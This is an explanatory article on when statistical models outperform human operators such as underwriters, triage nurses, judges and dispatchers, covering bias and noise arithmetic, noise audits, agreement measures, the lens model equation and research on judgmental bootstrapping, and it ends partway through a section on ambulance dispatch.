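# Human operators and statistical models: consistency, cost and oversight in operational decisions

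## What operators and models decide, and how variability is measured

Insurers, shops, hospitals and courts repeatedly make the same kinds of decisions, such as what premium to charge, how much stock to order, which patient a doctor should see first, and whether to release a defendant before trial. They can leave each case to a trained person's judgement, apply a fixed formula to the recorded facts, or combine the two. Unlike a formula, people often give different answers when given the same facts, and how much their answers vary helps determine which arrangement makes fewer and smaller mistakes.

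In autumn 2025, 34 ambulance nurses in one region of Sweden read the same written description of a patient and sorted the patient by urgency (triage), using four colours from green for the least urgent to red for the most. Twelve nurses chose green, five yellow, six orange and eleven red. The case was one of thirty in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026), and one of nine on which the nurses used all four colours. Their triage scale begins with a score that adds up points for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and 33 of the 34 nurses got a green score. Nine nurses then applied a warning sign from the scale's list, which moved the patient straight to red. Another thirteen raised the colour manually, as the scale allows when a patient seems sicker than the score suggests, but they disagreed on how far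 to raise it.

The nurses are *operators*, people who make repeated decisions on an organisation's behalf, as underwriters, buyers, dispatchers, inspectors and judges also do. An *operational decision* is one of these repeated decisions, made under a policy that should treat similar cases alike. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the triage nurse, who decides alone for the whole hospital, so variability among nurses limits how accurate the hospital can be. A *statistical model* is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or a decision. Models range from very simple ones, such as the vital-signs score, to complicated ones, such as a machine-learning system trained on millions of past cases. A nurse who changes the score's green to orange makes an *override*.

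### Bias, noise and total error

A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads four kilograms too heavy, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. Collins uses this comparison in the blog post *Noise* to explain two terms that Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply to people in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Kahneman defines *bias* as the average error of a set of judgements and *noise* as the variability of the errors. Bias in this sense is a number rather than a habit of mind, a distinction Kahneman also drew for UBS. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) point out in *Precision in the Face of Noise* that a psychological tendency produces bias if everyone shares it, but noise if it differs from person to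 person.

Variability counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Sibony observes that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. An insurer likewise does not want a premium to depend on which underwriter happened to open the file. For other decisions, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) note in *(De)Noise* that variability may be worth having because it reflects differences in people's knowledge, experience or values. Measurement cannot determine whether variability is unwanted, so someone has to judge that for each type of decision.

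Bias and noise combine in a simple way. Let T be the right answer to a case and J the answer an operator gives, so that the error is J − T. Averaged over all the operators who might have received the case, the error is the bias, b. Any one operator's error is then b plus a deviation d, and the deviations average zero. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d². On averaging, the middle term vanishes, which leaves

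mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. That suits an insurer, which loses customers when it quotes too much and loses money on claims when it quotes too little.

If the right answer is a future event, such as next month's sales, even a forecaster who knew everything knowable today would make some error. This error adds the same amount to everyone's total, so a comparison between operators and models can ignore it. The equation holds for one case at a time, so over many cases one must average the squared biases, not the biases. A model that overprices half of all policies by 6 and underprices the other half by 6 has an average error of zero, but its squared error is 36 on every policy.

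### Three kinds of noise

Noise has parts of its own. *Level noise* comes from differences between operators in their average judgement: one underwriter quotes high on nearly everything, another low. *Pattern noise* comes from stable differences in how operators respond to particular cases, as when one underwriter worries about old buildings and a colleague worries about restaurants. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one operator's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance under fatigue or time pressure. The squares add up:

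noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise².

If total noise is 10, its square might split as 100 = 36 + 49 + 15. Because the parts add as squares, removing one reduces total noise by less than the size of that part. An organisation that perfectly corrected every operator's average would remove the 36, and noise would fall only from 10 to 8.

Authors define noise differently. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as a component of pattern noise, which would make the split 36 + 64. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "noise" only for occasion noise and "bias" for everything that stays with an operator. The arithmetic is the same under either convention, but figures from different works need converting to the same terms before they can be compared.

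A small table of invented sentences shows how to separate variation between people from variation within one person. It comes from Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, who surveyed American federal judges. Three judges sentence identical cases on three occasions, in years of prison:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second time | 4 | 5 | 6 |
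| Third time | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The nine sentences average 4 years, and their variance (the average squared distance from 4) is 1.78. The judges' own averages of 3, 5 and 4 have a variance of 0.67. The remaining 1.11 is occasion noise, which comes mostly from Judge Z and not at all from Judge Y. A defendant's sentence is therefore least predictable under Judge Z, even though Judge Z's average matches the overall average.

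The table cannot show whether the 0.67 is level noise or pattern noise. Judge Y may be severe in general or only towards this kind of offender, and telling which requires several different cases. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) covered twenty cases and found that almost all judges were severe in some and lenient in others. This points to pattern and occasion noise more than to level noise.

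### When averaging beats a model

Suppose a group of underwriters quotes monthly premiums that are on average 2 dollars too high, with a noise of 10 dollars. Their mean squared error is 4 + 100 = 104. A statistical model that always quotes 6 dollars too high has a mean squared error of 36 + 0 = 36. The model has three times the underwriters' bias but about a third of their mean squared error. A single underwriter with the same 2-dollar bias would need a noise below about 5.7 dollars to do better than the model.

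The insurer could instead have several underwriters price each policy and average their quotes. If they judge independently, averaging n quotes leaves the bias at 2 but reduces the squared noise to 100/n, so the error is 4 + 100/n. The error is 54 with two underwriters and 37.3 with three, which is still slightly worse than the model. With four it falls to 29, which is better than the model, but every policy then takes up four people's time.

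All of this depends on independence. When operators' deviations correlate, part of each deviation is common to the group, and averaging cannot remove it. Arbuzov gives the standard formula. With a correlation of ρ between any two operators, the squared noise of the average is

noise² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

which never falls below ρ × noise² however many people join. Put a correlation of 0.2 into the premium example and the insurer needs seven underwriters to beat the model instead of four. At 0.32 or above no number of them will do it. Arbuzov's own illustration is a panel of twelve whose lasting preferences correlate at 0.9: averaging reduces the effect of those preferences about as much as 1.1 independent people would. Their occasion noise does average out, so the panel's verdicts look steady while remaining almost as slanted as one member's.

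Shared training and discussion before a decision both produce this kind of correlation. Sibony describes a meeting in which the boss offers a forecast first and everyone else drifts towards it. The remedy is for people to write down their answers before anyone speaks. An organisation also cannot get the same benefit by asking one operator several times. With the split of 36 + 49 + 15, repeated questions reduce only the 15, and the error stays above 89 even if the operator has forgotten the earlier answers.

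### How to run a noise audit

A *noise audit* is a test in which several operators independently judge the same cases. The 1974 sentencing study was an early example, run before the term existed. Fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont passed sentence on identical files. This study and the Swedish nurse study show most of the steps of a noise audit.

1. The organisers choose cases that resemble the ordinary workload. Partridge and Eldridge listed twenty categories of crime, asked probation offices for real files that would not strike a judge as unusual, and changed the names, places and dates. The judges on the organising committee stayed out of the final selection because they would later be sentencing the same defendants on paper.
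2. Every operator receives the same information and answers on the same scale. Deshayes and colleagues tried out their cases on two specialist nurses who then took no part in the study. Vague cases spoil an audit: *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* warns that when a scenario leaves complaints or vital signs undefined, the same rater may read it differently at different times, and bad writing then passes for noise.
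3. The operators decide alone. The Swedish nurses could look up guidelines, as they would at work, but could not consult colleagues, and the researchers told them that no answer was correct in advance.
4. Some cases return later, in disguise if possible, so that occasion noise shows up separately. Neither study did this. In a single round, all three kinds of noise sit together in the spread of answers.
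5. The organisers measure the spread for each case and then average over cases.

For prices and other amounts, a convenient measure of spread is the difference between two operators' figures as a percentage of their average. In Collins's example, one operator recommends 200 dollars and another 400, so the difference is 200 on an average of 300, or about 67%. Averaging this percentage over every possible pair gives the expected difference between two operators picked at random. Executives tend to underestimate it. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% among one insurer's underwriters, while executives across industries had expected 10%.

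The audit does not need the right answer, T. One operator's error is J₁ − T and another's is J₂ − T, so subtracting one error from the other cancels T. For independent judgements, the average squared difference between two operators is twice the squared noise, so in the premium example it would be 200, whatever the correct premium. This makes the audit useful for decisions whose results take years to appear or never appear. But a bias that all operators share also cancels. An audit of the hypothetical underwriters would find their noise of 10 but would not detect that they quote 2 dollars too high.

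Judging cases on paper also differs from judging them at work. Partridge and Eldridge's judges never saw the defendants, but the two researchers doubted that a meeting would have made severe judges lenient and lenient ones severe, so they expected little change in the spread of sentences. They worried more that judges might indulge a harsh or trusting streak when nobody would actually go to prison. On the other hand, real files come from different probation officers, who see similar facts differently, and giving every judge the same file removed that source of variation. They concluded that their results reasonably approximated the courtroom. Clancy and colleagues, whose judges received only seven facts per case, treated their figures as indicators, not precise measures. The Swedish nurses could not question the patient or call a doctor, and only 34 of the 223 eligible nurses completed the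 task.

An organisation that cannot stage an audit may learn something from its records. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyses 239,521 ratings that experts gave to published biomedical papers. It fits an equation in which each expert has a general severity, which captures level noise, and a personal weighting of features such as novelty, which captures pattern noise. Differences between experts accounted for 61% of the variation, and differences between papers and journals for 7%. Shuffling the features at random cut the share due to personal weightings from 49% to 0.6%, which is good evidence that the weightings are real. The study has two weaknesses that a staged audit avoids. The papers had only about 1.2 ratings each, so the split rests largely on comparisons between experts who rated different papers, and the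 features derive from labels that the experts chose themselves.

### Measures of consistency

The *test-retest correlation* compares an operator's first and second judgements of the same cases. A value of 1 means that the second round reproduces the first up to a change of scale, and 0 means that the first does not help predict the second. Collins cites a figure of 0.63 for pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice. The measure does not detect constant shifts, so an operator who adds ten dollars to every quote the second time still gets a perfect correlation. It is also higher for more varied cases, even when the operator is equally erratic. With occasion noise² of 15, cases whose steady judgements have a variance of 135 give a correlation of 135/150, or 0.9, while more uniform cases with a variance of 15 give 15/30, or 0.5.

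For decisions that fall into categories, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree. It flatters them when one answer is common. If 90% of all answers are "approve", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this by taking the agreement beyond chance and dividing it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

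Two people who agreed on 90% of those cases would have a kappa of only 0.44. In *Development and Feasibility Study of a Triage Tool for Early Referral*, which concerns patients with chronic back and leg pain, different specialists agreed 93% of the time (kappa 0.79), and repeated ratings by the same rater agreed 96% of the time (kappa 0.89). Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle many judges and can count green against red as a worse disagreement than green against yellow. The Swedish nurses had an alpha of 0.60 across their thirty cases, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum.

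A third measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which repeated runs do not all give the same answer. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) uses it for clinical decisions by language models, the systems behind chatbots, with three runs per case in its main comparison. Flip rates are comparable only for equal numbers of runs, because more runs give more chances for an answer to differ. If a system gives its usual answer nine times in ten, two runs differ on 18% of cases, three runs on 27% and ten runs on 65%. A fixed formula has a flip rate of zero, but a language model can give different answers to the same case. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a model graded identical slide decks twice, and the two sets of grades had an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of only 0.77 to 0.78.

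None of these measures captures accuracy. A formula with a typing error has a flip rate of zero and a test-retest correlation of 1, and it will repeat its mistake on every case until somebody finds the error. Agreement between people has the same weakness because, as Arbuzov notes, two panels that share a bias agree more often. In the Swedish case, almost every nurse's vital-signs score for the patient was green, but this does not establish that the patient could safely wait, which Deshayes and colleagues did not set out to determine. Measuring bias requires cases with known answers, which are scarcer than repeated judgements. An organisation can therefore easily know how noisy its operators are but have little idea how biased its model is.

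People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what an organisation should do. Some think it should replace the operator with a statistical model, because operators' noise usually does more harm than the model's bias. Others think operators should keep their discretion, including the power to override a model, because they often have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that they know and the model does not use. A third group thinks the organisation should divide the decisions, giving the model those it handles reliably and giving operators those where their knowledge adds something.

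## The case for replacing operators with a consistent rule

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' own predictions about patients with those made by putting the same facts through a formula, and his evidence favoured the formula. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) traces the case for replacing judges with equations back to his work, and most later reviews agree with him. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), Grove and Meehl concluded in 1996 that formulas were at least as accurate as unaided judgement in most settings. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) cites two more reviews for the same conclusion, one by Grove and colleagues (2000) and one of hiring and admissions by Kuncel and colleagues (2013). This conclusion holds even for formulas that only add up scores.

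Most of these formulas are *linear models*, which multiply each recorded fact by a fixed weight and add the results. In 2001 the psychologists Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes wrote, in a passage quoted by Yu and Kuncel, that "whenever possible, human judges should be replaced by simple linear models". Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein attribute much of the formulas' success to their lack of noise.

An organisation that keeps records of outcomes can choose the weights that best predict those outcomes. Without such records, it can build a *model of the operator* by choosing the weights that best reproduce an operator's past decisions. Researchers call using this model in the operator's place *judgmental bootstrapping*, a term that goes back to Dawes. The model often predicts better than the operator, even though it takes its weights from the operator and uses no fact that the operator lacked. The reason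 for this is the core of the case for replacement.

### Managers who are right on average

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) studied factories, where managers repeatedly decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. The usual mathematical approach was to write down the factory's costs and calculate the cheapest plan. Bowman instead took the numbers in his rules from the managers' past decisions.

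According to Bowman's theory, as described in Remus (1974), *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, experienced managers have learned which facts matter and, on average, give them about the right weight. On any particular day, however, moods and irrelevant events cause them to depart from that average. A rule that always uses their average weights should therefore do better than the managers themselves. It may even do better than the calculated plan, which is optimal only for a simplified version of the factory.

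To build such a rule, an analyst lists the facts the manager had at each past decision and fits an equation by regression. A simple one might be

production = a + b₁ × forecast sales − b₂ × current stock.

The regression finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that bring the equation closest to what the manager ordered. The next month, someone enters the new forecast and stock figure into the equation and orders the amount it gives.

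Bowman also needed a reason to think that erratic decisions cost more than a wrong average. He pictured the cost curve as a dish, where small errors near the bottom cost almost nothing but costs climb steeply up the sides. Remus works this out for a cost that rises with the square of the error, so the average avoidable cost is proportional to the squared bias plus the variance, the same sum as the mean squared error in the previous section. The erratic part costs more than the bias if and only if the bias is smaller than one standard deviation. Suppose the best output is 1,000 units, and a manager orders 1,020 on average with a standard deviation of 50. The squared bias is 400 and the variance is 2,500, so a rule that always orders 1,020 removes 86% of the avoidable cost. If the manager's average were 1,100 with the same standard deviation, a rule that always orders 1,100 would remove only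 20%.

Bowman tried his method on companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. Armstrong reports that the fitted rule would have improved on managers' decisions in three of the four. These results were calculated from past records, so they leave out anything that managers or suppliers would have done differently in response to the rule.

Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, looked for the limits of the theory at an electronics firm. According to Armstrong, a simple rule with two variables would have let the firm carry 25% less stock while improving its service. The rule did considerably better than the manager on the first production plan, when there was little information about future sales. By the time the manager revised the plan, reliable information about the sales of particular items had arrived, and the manager's decisions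 were clearly better. The rule could only reproduce an average response to the information it contained, and it did not include the new sales information.

Remus lists other conditions. The manager must have finished learning the job, the rule must include all the facts the manager uses, and the decision must recur often enough to supply data. If circumstances change, the analyst can refit the rule to the most recent decisions, as Kunreuther proposed.

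Experiments gave more support to Bowman's claim that inconsistency harms managers' decisions than to his claim that managers are right on average. In 1974, Moskowitz gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, with sales forecasts of low, medium and high error. Armstrong reports that the managers' models made better decisions than the managers did at every level of error, and that no manager beat his own model. *Information and Decision Systems for Production Planning*, a 1975 experiment on the same kind of scheduling, also supported Bowman's hypotheses. But when Remus had undergraduates run competing firms in a business game for eight periods, the lower-ranked teams were both more erratic and more biased. Earlier production experiments that he reviews had also found both faults in poor performers. His players were beginners whose bias shrank as they played, so the result does not show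 that experienced managers are biased, but it does mean that an organisation should check its managers' average decisions for bias before basing a rule on them.

### Why a model of the operator can beat the operator

The *lens model equation* makes the argument exact. It comes from a framework by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, and Tucker gave it its usual form in 1964. Take a set of loan applications, and record for each one the facts the operator saw, the operator's judgement of the risk, and what happened to the loan. Then fit two linear rules to the same facts, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the operator's judgement. The operator's accuracy is

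r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The symbols are all correlations:

- r is the correlation between the operator's judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the rule that predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the recorded facts, at least by a linear rule.
- Rs is the correlation between the operator's judgements and the rule fitted to them. It measures how closely the operator sticks to fixed weights.
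- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two rules. It is 1 if the operator weights the facts in the best proportions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgement that the two rules leave unexplained. It is positive if the operator tends to depart from the fitted rule in the right direction.

The equation follows from splitting the outcome and the judgement into two parts each. When both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the outcome is the sum of a predicted part, with a standard deviation of Re, and a remainder, with a standard deviation of √(1 − Re²). The judgement splits in the same way, with Rs in place of Re. Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the facts, and therefore with both predicted parts. So only two products contribute to r. The product of the predicted parts gives the first term, and the product of the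 remainders gives the second.

A model of the operator applies the same weights to every case, so its Rs is 1, the second term is zero and its accuracy is G·Re. Suppose that a loan underwriter has nearly the best weights (G = 0.95), that the facts predict the outcome fairly well (Re = 0.7) and that the underwriter is moderately consistent (Rs = 0.8). If C is zero, the underwriter's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.532, and the model's is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The gain of 0.133 comes entirely from applying the underwriter's own weights consistently.

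Now suppose that some of the underwriter's departures from the rule are well founded. The second term becomes C × 0.714 × 0.6, or 0.43 × C, and the underwriter draws level with the model when C reaches about 0.31. C thus measures what the linear rule misses, whether that is a fact nobody recorded or a combination of facts that simple addition cannot represent. In general the two tie when

C = [G·Re / √(1 − Re²)] × √[(1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)].

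This break-even value falls quickly as the outcome becomes harder to predict. With Re at 0.3 instead of 0.7, the underwriter needs a C of only 0.10. When the recorded facts are poor predictors of the outcome, even modest extra knowledge justifies keeping the operator.

The equation cannot detect the kind of bias that Remus found, because constant errors do not affect r, just as they do not affect the test-retest correlation. Rs is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because an underwriter who always reacts the same way to an unrecorded fact has an Rs below 1 but no occasion noise. Repeating some cases helps to separate occasion noise from stable reactions like this one. If the test-retest correlation is 0.81, occasion noise alone limits Rs to 0.9, the square root of 0.81, and any further shortfall comes from something stable that the linear rule leaves out.

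A model of one operator also removes only part of the noise in an organisation. If an insurer built a separate model of each underwriter, each model would be consistent, but a customer's premium would still depend on whose model priced the policy. In the earlier split of 100 = 36 + 49 + 15, the models would remove the occasion noise of 15, along with any pattern noise that fixed weights cannot express. To remove the rest, the insurer has to choose one rule for everybody. Armstrong suggests modelling at least five experts and taking the median of their weights. He also recommends using seldom more than five facts and more than a hundred real cases.

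### How often the models win

In the best-known test, from 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a model of each clinician's judgments on 123 of the patients and tested it on the other 738. 79% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Armstrong reports that the figure was 72% when the models were built from only 86 patients.

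Dawes tested the method on his own university's admissions. He fitted a rule to a committee's ratings of 384 applicants for a doctoral programme in psychology. The committee had admitted nobody whom the rule placed in the bottom 55%, so it could have admitted the same people without reading those files. A year later, the rule's scores correlated about twice as strongly with the students' success as the committee's own ratings did, but that comparison covers only 19 students, too few to show how large the advantage was. The time saved is easier to establish. Armstrong describes a hospital where twelve physicians each spent about eight minutes on each of 200 internship applications and then met for two full days. This took 64 physician-days in total, whereas a clerk could enter the data into a model in less than a day.

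Armstrong found eleven studies that compared experts' forecasts with models of the experts. The models were more accurate in eight, tied in two and less accurate in one. He classes six of the gains as large, but one of these was a 6.4% cut in average error, in a study of managers who forecast advertising sales at *Time* magazine. In another, three interviewers predicted job performance with an average correlation of only about 0.06, which left a lot of room for improvement. Five of the eleven studies also tested the models on the same cases used to build them.

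The models did worse than the people they were modelled on in only one case, that of the Israeli army, where 116 interviewers had rated the chances of success of 26,197 conscripts. The interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230 with later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for the models' ratings. Interviewers had favoured conscripts who seemed independent, a trait with no obvious bearing on discipline, and the models applied that preference without exception. Consistency improves an operator's predictions only if the weights point in the right direction, and makes them worse if the weights point in the wrong direction (that is, if G is negative).

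Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected a much larger body of evidence. They took the terms of the lens model equation from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements; the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. The average values in the working paper were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the operator (r) | 0.55 |
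| Accuracy of a model of the operator (G·Re) | 0.64 |
| Match of weights (G) | 0.81 |
| Predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.79 |
| Consistency of the operator (Rs) | 0.80 |
| Valid departures from the rule (C) | 0.05 |

At these averages, operators would need a C of about 0.35 to match their models, seven times what they had. The model was also more accurate on average in every category of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. Its lead was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when operators were less consistent or less expert.

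The average C is probably too low to represent ordinary work. Many of the studies were laboratory tasks in which the experimenter generated the outcomes from the same few facts that the participants saw, so there was nothing else for them to know. Karelaia and Hogarth also assumed that C was zero when an experimental paper didn't report it. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the facts for themselves, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. The higher figure is still far below 0.35, but those tasks are the most like an underwriter's or a nurse's. The models' average of 0.64 is also somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated it on the same cases they had used to fit the rules.

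Later work adjusted these estimates without reversing them. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* covered 31 studies with 1,151 participants. In it, Kaufmann and Wittmann argued that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for flaws such as measurement error. Measurement error in the outcome lowers every correlation with it, and so shrinks the difference between two such correlations. When they made such corrections, the estimated gain from replacing people with models of themselves went up. They found larger gains for objective outcomes than for subjective ones or test scores. Unlike Karelaia and Hogarth, they found no clear evidence that the gain depended on whether the judge was a novice or an expert.

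The gain is common but usually modest. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that these models improve judgement "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Armstrong, an enthusiast, omits "slightly" when quoting this phrase.

### Consistency or better weights

A rule fitted to outcomes can be more accurate than an operator because it applies its weights consistently and because those weights may be better. The lens model equation separates these two effects. In the worked example, replacing the underwriter with a model of the underwriter raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.67. Correcting the weights as well would raise it only to 0.70, the value of Re, so consistency accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain.

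In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, the loss of accuracy is split more evenly between poor weights and inconsistency. G (the quality of the weights) and Rs (consistency) multiply each other, so a G of 0.81 and an Rs of 0.80 each lower the operator's accuracy by about a fifth from what the facts allow. But a minority of tasks with very poor weights pulled down the average G. At the median G of 0.91, poor weights lower accuracy only about half as much as inconsistency does.

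In many cases the exact weights hardly matter, as Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974. They gave each fact a random positive weight and applied the same weights to every case. On average, these rules matched or beat human judges in five tasks. Equal weights did better still, and also beat the models of the judges in the data that Dawes and Corrigan reanalysed. In 1979 Dawes wrote of the "robust beauty" of such improper models, which are linear rules whose weights nobody has optimised.

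The explanation is that a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. Suppose two test scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.5. One rule counts them equally and another counts the first one double. The two rules' totals correlate at 0.98, so they rank candidates almost identically. Even if the scores are unrelated, the totals correlate at 0.95. Reversing a weight's sign does far more damage than doubling the weight. Equal weights also have an advantage over fitted ones when data are scarce. As *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* notes, they vary less than weights estimated by regression, which shift with every new sample. An organisation that uses equal weights accepts a little bias in return for less variance, as it does when it replaces an operator with a rule.

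Yu and Kuncel pushed the idea further with real hiring records. A consulting firm had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, which gave them three samples. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the seven ratings into an overall judgement. Yu and Kuncel compared how well different ways of combining the ratings predicted the supervisors' later assessments of performance. For one method they drew seven random positive weights and applied them to every candidate. For another they drew new random weights for each candidate, to imitate someone with no consistency at all. They repeated both 10,000 times. The correlations with job performance were:

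| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for all (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

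At Company B, all 10,000 sets of random weights beat the psychologists in both samples, and at Company A, 77% did. The psychologists at Company B were hardly more accurate than a procedure that used new random weights for each candidate, although they may have known things about the candidates that the seven ratings left out.

On these figures, consistency accounts for most of the difference between the psychologists and the best-fitting weights at Company B, and almost none of it at Company A. But the bottom row overstates the accuracy of fitted weights, because Yu and Kuncel chose and tested them on the same candidates. The standard correction for the number of ratings and candidates (adjusted R²) lowers the three values to roughly 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27. After this correction, fitted weights have almost no advantage over arbitrary weights at Company A and a small advantage at Company B.

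In this experiment, "consistency" includes both applying the same standard to every candidate and making each psychologist's judgments steadier. Between 23 and 30 psychologists assessed each sample, and Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to measure each one's accuracy separately. Some of the gain must therefore come from replacing the psychologists' different standards with one rule. The most erratic procedure may also be an unfairly weak comparison. Its random weights do not add up to the same total each time, so a mediocre candidate who happens to draw large weights can get a high score. A psychologist who shifts attention from leadership to communication would not inflate a score in quite that way.

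An organisation with good records of outcomes should still fit its weights to those outcomes. In the *Time* study, a rule fitted to actual sales beat models of the managers' judgements. In a study of life-insurance agents that Armstrong reviews, a rule that gave equal weight to facts chosen for their relation to outcomes beat models of sixteen sales managers' judgements, apparently because the sales managers had been looking at the wrong facts. Without such records, the simplest defensible rule is to put the facts that experts consider relevant on a common scale, give each the sign they expect, and add them up.

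Such a rule still relies on people. Someone has to decide which facts belong in it and whether each one raises or lowers the score, and Meehl pointed out that a rare fact outside the formula, such as a broken leg, can override everything in it. The formulas in Yu and Kuncel's experiment also needed the psychologists, who had met the candidates or studied their tests and supplied all seven ratings. The formulas replaced only the last step, in which each psychologist combined the seven ratings into a single number. Yu and Kuncel are reluctant to hand over even that step completely, partly because managers and candidates tend to distrust a purely mechanical decision. They suggest that assessors could choose their own weights and let a computer apply them.

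## The case for leaving operators discretion

A formula can use only recorded facts and serve only the goals its designers wrote down. An operator often knows more about a case, and may be trying to avoid a bad outcome that the designers forgot. Defenders of discretion also argue that some operators have intuitions worth trusting, and that an organisation may want some of the differences between its operators.

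### Facts outside the model

The best-known argument for departing from a formula is Meehl's example of the broken leg. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. Refitting the equation would not help, because broken legs are so rare that the data may not contain one. A person does not need such data to know that a broken leg tends to keep people at home.

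Operators come across many kinds of facts like this. An underwriter may hear that the shop next door stores fireworks, and a buyer may know that roadworks will cut off a store next week. Each kind is too rare for a regression to weight, but there are so many kinds that together they could matter in a fair number of cases. In the lens model equation, they raise C, the term for well-founded departures from the rule.

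Meehl himself replied that people think they see exceptions like the broken leg too often. In a 1989 article with Dawes and David Faust, he concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula introduce more errors than they correct. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to change the outcome, but most supposed exceptions, such as a loan applicant who seemed evasive, are much less clear.

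The more accurate a formula is, the stronger an operator's reasons for overruling it need to be. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an operator corrects six of its ten mistakes. If the operator also wrongly changes six of the 90 correct predictions, or about 7%, there is no overall gain in accuracy. If the formula gets only 70 right and the operator again corrects 60% of the mistakes, the gain disappears only when the operator wrongly changes 18 of the 70 correct predictions, or about 26%.

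Another reply is that an operator's knowledge can go into the formula. Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of information used from the way it is combined. A formula can include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Grove and Meehl cite a 1941 scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its inputs were psychiatrists' own judgements, some of them highly theoretical, and it still predicted better than the clinicians did.

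This works for facts common enough to justify their own box on the form, but not for rare ones like the broken leg. A designer could add a box for "any other decisive fact", but an operator who can tick that box still has discretion. Even for common facts, someone has to fill in the form.

### What an emergency dispatcher knows

The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. Two people, usually a critical care clinician and an allocator, watch the whole list for the 15 or so incidents that justify sending a specialist team with the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent more than 50 hours with these dispatchers and also kept detailed records of their interactions over five shifts.

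The dispatchers work in three steps. Each call first appears as a single line on a list, and they decide whether to open it. They open more than half. They then decide whether to find out more by listening to the call or contacting someone at the scene, which they do for fewer than 2% of calls. Finally the clinician decides whether to send a team. The information changes at each step, and much of it never enters a database:

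| What the dispatchers use | Where they find it | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Incident code, place, rough age, a few words of text | One line on the electronic call list | Nothing new |
| The call-taker's fuller notes | The same system, after a click | Nothing new, though the notes vary in detail |
| Background sounds and answers to follow-up questions | Live telephone, radio or video | Audio and video feeds, and a way to ask questions |
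| Which teams are busy and when they will be free | Memory, refreshed by conversation | A new log that somebody keeps up to date |
| The skills and equipment of nearby ambulance crews | Memory, because the documents are often wrong | Reliable records of every crew |
| Hospital capacity and equipment faults that day | Memory or paper | Fresh entries throughout a 12-hour shift |
| Wind, cloud and visibility on the route | Several separate systems | Links between those systems |

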